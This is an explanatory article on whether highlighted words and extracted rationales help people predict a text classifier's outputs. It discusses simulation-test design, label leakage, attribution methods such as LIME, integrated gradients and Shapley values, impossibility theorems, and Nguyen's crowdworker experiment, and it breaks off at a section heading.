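# Do highlighted words and extracted rationales help people predict a text classifier?

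## What it means to predict a text classifier

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Many classifiers rely on thousands or millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers have built explanation methods that pick out the words in a document that mattered to the output. The usual argument for these methods is that they help people understand the model. One way to test this is to ask people to predict the model's output and see whether the highlighted words make their predictions more accurate.

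*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) discusses a negative film review that a neural network classified as positive. The reviewer calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and warns that anyone who agrees will share the reviewer's disappointment at this film. The reviewer adds that Martin can be hilarious and has produced some of the best laughs in cinema, but "you won't find any of them here". In the explanation for the network's output, "funniest" and "hilarious" were among the words that counted towards positive, and "disappointment" was among the strongest words against.

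Those words make the mistake look understandable, because the network seems to have treated praise for the star as praise for the film. But the reader knows only the network's output for this one review, and perhaps suspects that "hilarious" pushes the output towards positive whatever the rest of the sentence means. That suspicion could easily be wrong. Deleting "hilarious" might not change the output, and the network might classify the next review containing the word as negative. Prediction experiments test whether such suspicions are correct.

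An attribution is a number that measures how much a word counted for or against the model's output. A highlight colours or marks words according to their attributions. An extracted rationale is a subset of the input words or sentences that a method presents as the basis of the prediction. The rest of the text is often hidden, so a reader of the Martin review might see "funniest" and "hilarious" but never "disappointment". Highlights and rationales are local explanations, meaning that they concern one prediction. A global explanation, such as a list of the words with the largest weights in the whole model, describes the model's behaviour across texts.

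### Where the tests come from

The idea goes back to a stricter one, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) called "simulatability". A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends on how simple the model is and involves no explanation. Many researchers regard linear models, which add up one weight per word, as transparent, but with enough words the sum would take a person too long to work through. Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network could then be more transparent than the linear model.

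Working through a large neural classifier by hand is impractical. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a looser approach, using simple experiments with lay people to measure the quality of an explanation without a real application. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must determine how to change the input to get a different output.

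Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the name "counterfactual simulation" but changed the task, because asking people to invent edits does not scale well. Their participants see a text, the model's output for it and an explanation, and then guess the output for an altered version that the experimenters supply. For example, their model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An algorithm changed the text to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model's output stayed the same. Counterfactual simulation in the rest of this literature generally means this kind of guess. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of question answering, describes it as two predictions by the same guesser, one from the original input, the original output and the altered input, and the other from all of these plus the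 explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind something closer to an editing test, in which a person rewrites a text to lower the model's confidence or flip its prediction. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people do this with hotel reviews while the model's confidence updated on screen. Arora and colleagues argued that guessing an output may be too much to ask after a handful of examples, because it requires a sense of how all the words in a review combine, whereas someone who has spotted two or three words that move the model can already use them in an edit. The edits have to be restricted, because anyone can flip a decent classifier's prediction on a positive film review by writing that the film is dreadful, without understanding that classifier. Arora and colleagues forbade changes to the experience a review conveyed, so people could change "My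 husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

The score in the guessing tests is simulation accuracy: the share of cases in which a person correctly guesses the model's output, whether or not that output is true. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the formula for a student S, human or machine, who tries to imitate a teacher model T:

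A(S, T) = E over texts x of [ 1 if S(x) = T(x), otherwise 0 ]

The value of an explanation is then the accuracy of a student who learned from examples with explanations minus the accuracy of a student who learned from the same examples without them. This calculation does not use the true label of x.

### The model's output and the true label

Much of the research on highlighted words measures whether people get the right answer, not whether they can predict the classifier. In Lai and Tan (2019), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and got 51.1% right unaided, slightly more with highlights alone, and 61.9% when they saw the classifier's predicted label. These results don't show how well people understood the classifier, because the participants were never guessing its output.

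*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses three functions to distinguish predicting a model's output from predicting the true label. The function f maps each text to its true label, g maps each text to the model's output, and z marks the model's errors, where f and g disagree. Simulation tests measure how well people approximate g, studies of assisted decisions measure how well they approximate f, and studies of trust measure how well they approximate z.

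Chen and colleagues then prove that an explanation derived from g alone can improve people's guesses about g. Once people can see the model's output, though, it cannot improve their guesses about f or z unless they bring some knowledge of the task themselves. They give the example of an alien who reads no human language and has to sort documents by topic. Highlighting "basketball" can teach the alien that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether sports is the right answer.

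So results about decision quality do not carry over to predicting a classifier, or the reverse. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which supplied explanations. It found that supplying them did not significantly improve decision quality. That is discouraging for explanations as decision aids, but it leaves open whether they help people predict a model. Conversely, a person who could predict a classifier perfectly and copied its outputs would be wrong as often as the classifier. Guo and colleagues regard the ability to predict outputs as a proxy, and would prefer that researchers name the decision an explanation is supposed to improve. That seems fair, although some decisions depend directly on predicting the model, such as whether to let it run unsupervised on a new batch of documents.

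### How to score well without understanding the model

If an experimenter shows someone the Martin review with "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted as the words behind the classifier's output, and asks what the output was, "positive" is an easy guess. It matches the output, even though the review is negative. The guesser only had to assume that cheerful words go with the positive class. This problem is called label leakage, where the explanation reveals the answer to the test item without showing anything about how the model works.

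Leakage is hard to avoid because an explanation, as Guo and colleagues define it, is a function of both the input and the prediction, so it will tend to contain some trace of the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a method that highlights the first word of a text whenever the model outputs one class and the second word whenever it outputs the other. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict the output 100% of the time without knowing why the model produces it. Real methods can reveal the prediction just as directly. Hase and Bansal give the example of LIME, a popular attribution method that displays the model's predicted probability along with the word weights.

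An explanation that leaks the output isn't necessarily bad, since in ordinary use people see the output anyway. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of free-text explanations, estimates that explanations written by humans leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. It corrects the score for leakage instead of penalising the explanation. With highlights, leakage is hard to separate from useful information about the classifier. A person who guesses "positive" from "hilarious" has used real information about what drove the output, but the correct guess doesn't show that this information will help with another review.

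The other problem is the task-knowledge shortcut, in which people guess the model's output by judging the true label themselves, without using any explanation. People and classifiers are both good at telling whether a film review is positive, so they will mostly agree.

How much agreement does this buy? Suppose a model is right on 90% of reviews and a reader who knows nothing about it labels 95% of reviews correctly. With two classes, the reader and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, that happens with probability

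0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The reader "predicts" the model 86% of the time. Now suppose the experimenter picks the test reviews so that the model is right on exactly half of them:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50

Agreement falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss, however well the reader labels, provided the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

Balancing also makes real understanding easier to detect. If explanations taught readers to foresee half of the model's mistakes but changed nothing on the reviews it gets right, readers' overall accuracy would rise more on a balanced set, where mistakes make up a larger share of the reviews.

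| Reader | Model right on 90% of test reviews | Model right on 50% of test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 95% correctly, knows nothing of the model | 86% | 50% |
| Labels equally well, and foresees half of the model's errors | 90.5% | 72.5% |

The same improvement in understanding adds 4.5 points in the first column and 22.5 in the second. With a few dozen participants, a 4.5-point difference would very likely be indistinguishable from noise. Nguyen similarly argues that, in real data, a classifier's errors are the most revealing test items because readers who rely on their own opinion of the text will guess wrong.

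This calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but sarcastic or muddled reviews mislead both. If the reader mislabels 20% of the reviews that the model gets wrong, instead of 5%, agreement on the balanced sample rises to 57.5%, even though the reader knows nothing about the model. The effect can be larger, at least for machines. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models standing in for human guessers scored above 70% on several balanced datasets when given only a task description and the class names. Balancing therefore doesn't remove the need for a comparison group.

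A different remedy is to pick a task that people can't do well. Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, where people already know the answers and the model copies them, from discovery tasks, where they don't. Sentiment classification is an emulation task. Arora and colleagues chose spotting fake hotel reviews because it is a discovery task. Their models were right on 88% to 90% of reviews, against roughly 60% for people in earlier research. With 0.90 and 0.60 in the formula, the shortcut predicts the model's answer only 58% of the time. The drawback is that the findings concern tasks where readers have little intuition, and a highlight on "my" or "family" in a hotel review might affect readers very differently from a highlight on "hilarious" in a film review.

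### Design choices that separate the studies

Studies that report "simulation accuracy" can differ in whether people see the explanation while guessing the classifier's output. Nguyen's participants saw highlights on the text whose output they had to guess, so a high score means that the highlights conveyed the output for that text. Hase and Bansal, in their forward test, and Arora and colleagues showed explanations only during a learning phase and withheld them on the test items. The explanations therefore could not give away the answers, and a good score means that people learned something that applies to new texts, though the test also depends partly on memory. Counterfactual simulation falls between these designs, because people guess the output for an altered text while seeing the explanation for the original. They could take a shortcut by always answering that the output stayed the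 same, which Hase and Bansal prevented by making sure that half the alterations changed it.

Studies also differ in what they compare explanations with. The obvious comparison is the same texts with no explanation. Nguyen instead compared explanation methods with randomly chosen words. This may inflate the apparent benefit of real highlights, because random words presented as important to the model may mislead people who would have guessed well from the plain text. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared four levels of heatmap accuracy on time series, from full overlap with the region that determined the class to 55% overlap. That design can show whether accurate heatmaps help more than inaccurate ones, but not whether either helps more than no heatmap. Other studies test the same people before and after they see explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict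 Model Behavior?* (2026) did with language models' verbal accounts of their own answers. Each person then serves as their own control, but people may do better on a second attempt even without an explanation.

Finally, the score depends on which predictions go into the test. Nguyen sampled up to 50 documents for each combination of true label and output, and Hase and Bansal gave correct and incorrect predictions equal weight. Scores from such samples don't measure the accuracy a person would reach in everyday use, where a 90% accurate model errs on one review in ten, not one in two. But in a sample that mirrors everyday use, a person could predict the model's output on nine out of ten reviews just by judging correctly whether each review is positive or negative.

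## How highlights are computed and what they can reveal in principle

People can use highlights to predict a classifier only if the highlights contain enough information. For a linear model they mostly do, but for a neural network it depends on how the method scores the words and what the reader wants to predict. Some methods estimate how the output would change if a word were removed, while others divide the output among the words. These two kinds of score can lead a reader to quite different predictions.

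### Linear models

A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It multiplies the count of each word by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = b + Σ over words w of β_w × x_w

Here x_w is the count of word w in the text, β_w is its weight and b is a constant. Many classifiers replace the raw count with a TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that few documents contain. Logistic regression then turns the score s into the probability of the positive class, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score above zero means the positive class is more likely. The attribution for a word is its weight times its value, β_w × x_w.

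Suppose b is 0, "hilarious" has a weight of +1.5, "charming" +1 and "dull" −2, and the other words in a review have weights of zero. A review that contains "hilarious" and "dull" once each scores −0.5, which is a 38% probability of positive. If someone replaces "dull" with "charming", the score becomes +2.5 and the probability 92%. The same subtraction works for any edit from x to x′:

s(x′) − s(x) = Σ over words w of β_w × (x′_w − x_w)

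Nothing else in the text affects the prediction, so a reader with the weights could predict the classifier's output on every altered review perfectly. However, highlights on the original review would show only "hilarious" and "dull". The reader could use them to work out the effect of deleting either word, but would need the global list of weights to work out the effect of adding "charming". If the classifier adjusts for document length, deleting one word also slightly changes the values of the others. Arora and colleagues used the transparency of linear models by training a linear student to imitate a neural classifier and showing people the student's weights.

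### Scoring words in a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for "dull", because the word's effect depends on the words around it. The most direct way to score it is to delete it and run the classifier again. Nguyen calls this word omission:

omission(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where ŷ is the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. If deleting "dull" lowers the probability of negative from 0.9 to 0.6, "dull" scores 0.3. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) extends the idea to phrases and to units inside the network, and also looks for words whose removal improves the decision, which can reveal what misled the model. For logistic regression, omission ranks the words exactly as their weights and frequencies do. For a neural network, as Nguyen points out, it estimates each word's contribution separately and may not be the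 best ranking.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many words at once. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the version for text, LIME picks a random number of words, picks that many words at random from the document, and deletes them. It repeats this, often 5,000 times, and runs the classifier on every damaged copy. Then it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs by choosing weights u that minimise

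Σ over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − u·z′)²

In this formula, f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which of the original words remain in it. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights become the highlights, and Ribeiro and colleagues allowed only K words to have nonzero weights to keep the explanation short.

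LIME roughly recovers the coefficients of a linear classifier, as it should. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives that a word's LIME weight is its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, up to a constant and small errors. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, obtained a similar result for linear functions, but they also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limit: if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

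Gradient methods score words without deleting any. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) measured the importance of words this way in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drawing on similar work in computer vision. One common score multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the products, which imitates "weight times value" in a linear model. Some versions use the absolute value of the gradient, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

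A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can miss the effect of a large change such as deleting a word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score gives x no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1.

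Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. In the flat-function example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in the function's output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

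Shapley values also add up to the total change, but come from the theory of how to divide a payoff among players who cooperated. Imagine adding the words of a text one by one in a random order and recording how much the score changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

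Here n is the number of words and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses these values, and proved that these values are the only additive attributions with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they are unique only for a given choice of v. Software can make a word "absent" by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral marker or swapping in words from other documents, and each choice can produce different scores. A 20-word text has 1,048,576 subsets, so in practice the software has to estimate the average from a sample.

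Integrated gradients also has uniqueness theorems. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and it supplies four corrected versions. These theorems can't settle which method a reader should use to predict the model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. A small decrease in one input would lower the output only if that input were x₁, which fits integrated gradients. But setting either input to zero would lower the output by 1, which fits Shapley values better. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective", which is probably true unless the reader has a specific question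 about the model.

### Models that select a rationale first

The methods so far score the words after the classifier has made its prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the explanation into the classifier. Their model has two parts: a generator that reads the whole text and selects some words, and an encoder that reads only the selected words and makes the prediction. If z_t is 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other, training minimises the expected value of

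cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ × Σ z_t + λ₂ × Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The first term is the squared error of the encoder's prediction compared with the true rating y. It rewards sufficiency, meaning that the selected words are enough for a good prediction. The second term penalizes longer selections, and the third penalizes switches between selected and unselected words, so the model tends to select phrases rather than scattered words. In one beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", although nobody had marked such phrases in the training data.

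Training is difficult because the expected loss is a sum over all possible selections of words, and the average beer review in this dataset, at about 145 words, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues sampled a few at a time. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that this can give noisy estimates. Later models changed the length penalty. The objective in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) penalises departures from a chosen percentage of the text. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), Shen, Wu and colleagues let the user set the length.

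Researchers can also extract a rationale from an existing classifier. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a selector to pick the k words that carry the most information about the classifier's output. They estimated that information with a second network trained to reproduce the output from the selected words alone. The words are therefore sufficient for the second network, but the original classifier might respond to them differently.

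In Lei and colleagues' design, at least, the encoder uses only the extracted words. Editing the hidden words can still change the prediction, because the generator takes the full text as input. The edit can make it select a different rationale, which the encoder might classify differently.

### When words interact

Consider a classifier that reads only the words "not" and "good". "Good" alone scores +2, "not" alone scores 0, the two together score −2, and an empty text scores 0. Positive scores mean a positive prediction. There are two orders in which the words can arrive, so the Shapley values are easy to calculate:

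φ(good) = ½ × [(2 − 0) + (−2 − 0)] = 0

φ(not) = ½ × [(0 − 0) + (−2 − 2)] = −2

The word scores add up to −2, as they should. Deleting "good" changes the classifier's score from −2 to 0, but a reader who sees a score of zero for "good" would naturally infer that the word makes no difference.

We can compare the other methods on the same example. Computing gradients requires a function that is also defined between "absent" and "present", and the simplest one that fits the four scores is s = 2g − 4gn, where g and n range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For LIME, suppose the fit weights all four versions of the text equally.

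| Method | Score for "good" | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission, measured on the score | −2 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −4 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −2 |

Omission correctly predicts the effect of each single deletion, since removing "good" raises the score by 2 and removing "not" raises it by 4. But adding these effects suggests that deleting both words would raise the score by 6, when it actually rises by 2. The Shapley values correctly predict the effect of deleting both words, but not of deleting either one alone. None of the five methods shows that "good" adds 2 to the score in a review without "not", which readers need to know for most other reviews.

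The problem is that two numbers can't describe how this classifier treats four texts. Compare it with a classifier in which "not" always subtracts 2 and "good" does nothing:

| Text | Classifier with interaction | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | −2 | −2 |
| "good" | +2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values for "good" and "not" | 0 and −2 | 0 and −2 |

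Both classifiers give the same output and explanation for "not good", but they respond differently when someone deletes a word. Infinitely many classifiers share this output and explanation. Given the score for the full text, the Shapley values determine the score for the empty text and the difference between the scores for "good" alone and "not" alone, which is 2 in both columns. They don't determine the score for "not" alone, so deleting "good" could change the score by any amount.

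If the explanation listed three numbers, +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −4 for the pair, the reader could work out all four scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a related argument for scoring groups of features. It proves that ordinary attributions fail on some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group attributions can succeed on them. But the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the length of the text.

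### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which later appeared in the journal PNAS, prove a much more general result of this kind. They imagine a user who wants to know how a model responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value x_j. There are two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user must choose between them from the attribution for a single input. The theorem has four conditions:

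- The attribution method is complete: for every model, the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond x_j − δ and x_j + δ, and the baseline gives some probability to the parts of that interval more than δ away from x_j.
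- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that shows either candidate behaviour within δ of x_j and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between the two behaviours from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering correctly across all models with the first behaviour. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering correctly across all models with the second. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the second answer scores 0 for specificity and 1 for sensitivity. No rule can do better than guessing on these worst-case measures.

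The proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose f(x) = 1 and the output rises with the feature near x. If the average output is −1, the attribution is +2. If the function is then changed far from x so that the average becomes 3, the attribution becomes −2, although nothing near x has changed. Such changes can produce any attribution without altering the function near x, so two models with opposite behaviour near x can have identical scores. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

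A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients because both are complete and linear under standard conditions.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem may not be limited to rare worst-case models. First, they prove that for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to infer the direction or size of the response to a changed feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients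 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. These experiments make the theorem look more relevant to trained models, though none used text.

### How far the theorems reach for text

Text doesn't fit the third condition very well. The formal result is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete ones with "more than a few distinct values", but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. If a text has only one word and the baseline is its absence, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(present) − f(absent). This is exactly the effect of deleting the word, and the model's behavior on other inputs can't affect it. Attributions also equal deletion effects in longer texts if the words' effects add up.

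This doesn't make Shapley values reliable for classifiers in general, because interactions can cause the same problem, as "not good" shows. But the size of the error depends on how strong the interactions are. If the combination of "not" and "good" subtracted only 0.4 instead of 4, "good" would get a Shapley value of 1.8, and deleting it would lower the score by 1.6. A reader who took the Shapley value as the effect of deletion would be off by only 0.2 and would still get the direction right. So whether highlights mislead people about a particular classifier is partly an empirical question about that classifier.

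The theorem doesn't apply to word omission, plain gradients, LIME or extracted rationales, because they aren't both complete and linear. This doesn't guarantee that they work. Omission gives the exact effect of deleting a single word, but it may not help predict the effect of replacing that word. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but people can't make an infinitesimal change to a word.

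The theorem also concerns the model's output on changed inputs, not on the text being explained. For that text, completeness means that adding the SHAP scores to the baseline output gives the model's exact output. The same scores can still be an unreliable guide to how an edit would change it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the user has only one attribution to go on. Participants in experiments often see many explained texts, and some can try out edits. Bilodeau and colleagues show that querying the model repeatedly is a reliable way to learn how it responds, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. But in their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to ten features takes roughly 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%. A person editing reviews will make far fewer attempts and has to rely on prior ideas about which edits are worth trying.

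### What readers can learn without intuitions about the task

Chen and colleagues' proof, discussed earlier, that explanations can improve guesses about a model's output might seem to contradict the impossibility theorems. They use a causal diagram in which the text and the model determine the output, while a person's guess depends on the text and on the person's intuitions about the task, such as knowing that "dull" is a criticism. Without an explanation, nothing in the diagram connects the model to the guess once the text is fixed. An explanation computed from the model adds a connection, so the guess can correlate more closely with the output.

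This is a weak requirement, which even a highlight that merely encodes the predicted class would satisfy. The proof assumes that people process the available information rationally, and it puts no lower limit on how much they gain. It concerns the output for the same text, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider altered inputs, so the two results are compatible. To cover understanding across texts, Chen and colleagues sketch a version of the diagram in which each prediction a person sees can update the intuitions they bring to the next one, but they don't prove how much anyone would learn this way.

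Readers' intuitions matter a great deal when they predict a classifier's output for altered texts. Suppose "not good" is shown with scores of −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". Someone who knows no English has no reason to suspect that the words interact, and would probably expect no change from deleting "good". An English speaker might guess that "not" reverses "good" and correctly predict a positive output for "good" alone. But the same prediction would be wrong for the additive classifier, which has the same scores and outputs zero for "good" alone. In both cases the English speaker uses knowledge of English to fill the gap in the explanation, which works only if the classifier handles negation as people do.

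Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intuition that an explanation can activate. One is about relevance, such as the belief that a hotel's city shouldn't affect whether a review is fake. The other is about mechanism, meaning how a feature should affect the answer. An explanation can also challenge an intuition. In one dataset, "Chicago" does help identify fake reviews, because the fakes were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details about the location. A reader who works this out learns about the task as well as the classifier.

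One experiment tested the role of intuition by asking 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an artificial model's prediction and which of the two features it supposedly relied on. They agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features had their real names and 71% when the features were called A and B. Among the 70 people who held the expected intuitions, agreement with the same predictions was 91% when the explanation pointed to education and 84% when it pointed to age. Because everyone saw the model's answer, the experiment measured whether people accepted it, not whether they could predict it. It does show that people judge an explanation partly by whether it matches what they already believe.

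### Sufficient and necessary words

A set of words is sufficient for a prediction if the classifier makes the same prediction from those words alone. A set is necessary if removing only those words changes the prediction. In "not good", neither word alone is sufficient for a negative prediction, because "good" scores +2 and "not" scores 0. Each word is necessary, because deleting either one raises the score to zero or higher.

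Suppose a review contains two redundant words, "dreadful" and "awful", and the classifier outputs −2 if either or both are present, and 0 if neither is. Either word is sufficient for the negative prediction, so neither is necessary. Word omission gives each word a score of 0, while Shapley values give each −1. A rationale model with a strong length penalty might extract only "dreadful". Someone who sees that rationale can guess the output correctly, but deleting "dreadful" from the review would not change the prediction.

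An explanation that works well in one kind of experiment can fail in another. When people guess the classifier's output from the extracted words alone, those words mainly need to be sufficient. When people try to flip a prediction by deleting the words, the words need to be necessary, and anyone who replaces them also needs to know what effect the new ones will have. Lei and colleagues' objective rewards sufficiency and brevity but has no term for necessity.

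Nguyen measured something close to necessity by deleting words in order of importance until the prediction changed. For a neural network that classified film reviews, this took on average 6.4% of the words with omission scores, 6.6% with LIME based on 5,000 samples, and 19.7% with LIME based on 500, compared with 68% when words were deleted at random. For newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, it took 26.6% with omission scores. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words often determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence about a topic is spread over more of the text. If so, even a reader with very good highlights would have to rewrite much more of a newsgroup post than of a film review to change the prediction.

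These percentages share a weakness with every method based on deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues, writing about images, warn that a model's score may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. A review with its most important words missing is often ungrammatical, and the classifier may respond differently to a fluent rewrite that removes the same opinion.

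## Guessing the output with highlighted words in view

The most direct test of highlights is to show them to people and ask them to guess the classifier's output. Nguyen ran this test in August and September 2017 with workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a film review or a newsgroup post with 10 or 20 highlighted words, guessed the output of a neural network, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with 83% accuracy and posts as Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy.

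The highlighted words were those that contributed most to the network's output according to one of four methods: LIME with 500 samples, LIME with 5,000 samples, word omission, or a gradient method that Nguyen calls saliency. As a control, some workers saw randomly chosen words highlighted instead.

Five workers judged each text under each combination of method and number of words. About 400 workers per dataset made 8,100 judgements on 162 reviews and 7,200 on 144 posts. Nguyen deliberately sampled the network's mistakes, so the network was wrong on 38% of these reviews and 31% of these posts.

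### How often people guessed correctly

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, combining the results for 10 and 20 words.

| Highlighted words | Reviews, all | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Posts, all | Posts, network right | Posts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 56.9 | 44.5 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 52.0 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
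| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1 | 88.5 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| Omission | 86.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Saliency | 85.1 | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 76.8 |

On the reviews the network got wrong, workers who saw omission highlights guessed its output correctly 80.5% of the time. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that Nguyen's workers probably relied entirely on their prior beliefs, because they had no training phase and the network mostly agreed with human judgement. The result is hard to reconcile with this criticism, because the choice of highlights would have made no difference if the workers had relied on their own opinion of each review.

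The results for random words suggest that many workers barely used the rest of the review. When the network was right, workers shown random highlights guessed its output only 56.9% of the time, although anyone who read the review carefully could usually have worked it out. Workers were paid three cents per judgement, which gave them little reason to read closely. The quality checks also encouraged them to rely on the highlights. Workers had to pass a quiz, and one in five of the later tasks was a test question with an obvious answer, such as a review in which only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" were highlighted. Workers could do well on these questions by classifying only the highlighted words.

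So workers relied on prior beliefs, mainly about what individual words mean. They knew that "terrific" is praise and assumed that the network treated it as praise too.

Nguyen had no condition without highlights, but we can estimate what it might have shown. The reader from the earlier example, who labels 95% of reviews correctly and knows nothing about the network, would match its output on about 61% of this sample:

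(100 × 0.95 + 62 × 0.05) / 162 = 0.61

This is better than the 52.2% that workers achieved with random highlights, so random highlights probably made people less accurate. Omission highlights might then improve on plain text by about 26 points, rather than the 35 points by which they beat random highlights. For newsgroup posts, the same calculation gives 67.5%, only 11.5 points below the best method. That estimate may be too high, since lay readers probably find posts about religion harder to sort than film reviews.

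Showing more words didn't consistently help. On reviews, going from 10 to 20 words reduced accuracy for omission (from 88% to 85%), saliency and LIME with 5,000 samples. On posts, it raised accuracy for all three, most clearly for saliency (from 77% to 81%). This fits Nguyen's suggestion that the evidence is more spread out in posts than in reviews, but the differences are small and could partly be noise.

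Workers were also poor at recognising when the highlights were uninformative. On reviews, their average confidence was 3.40 with random words and 3.70 with saliency, a small difference given that their accuracy differed by 33 points.

### Replacing good words with random ones
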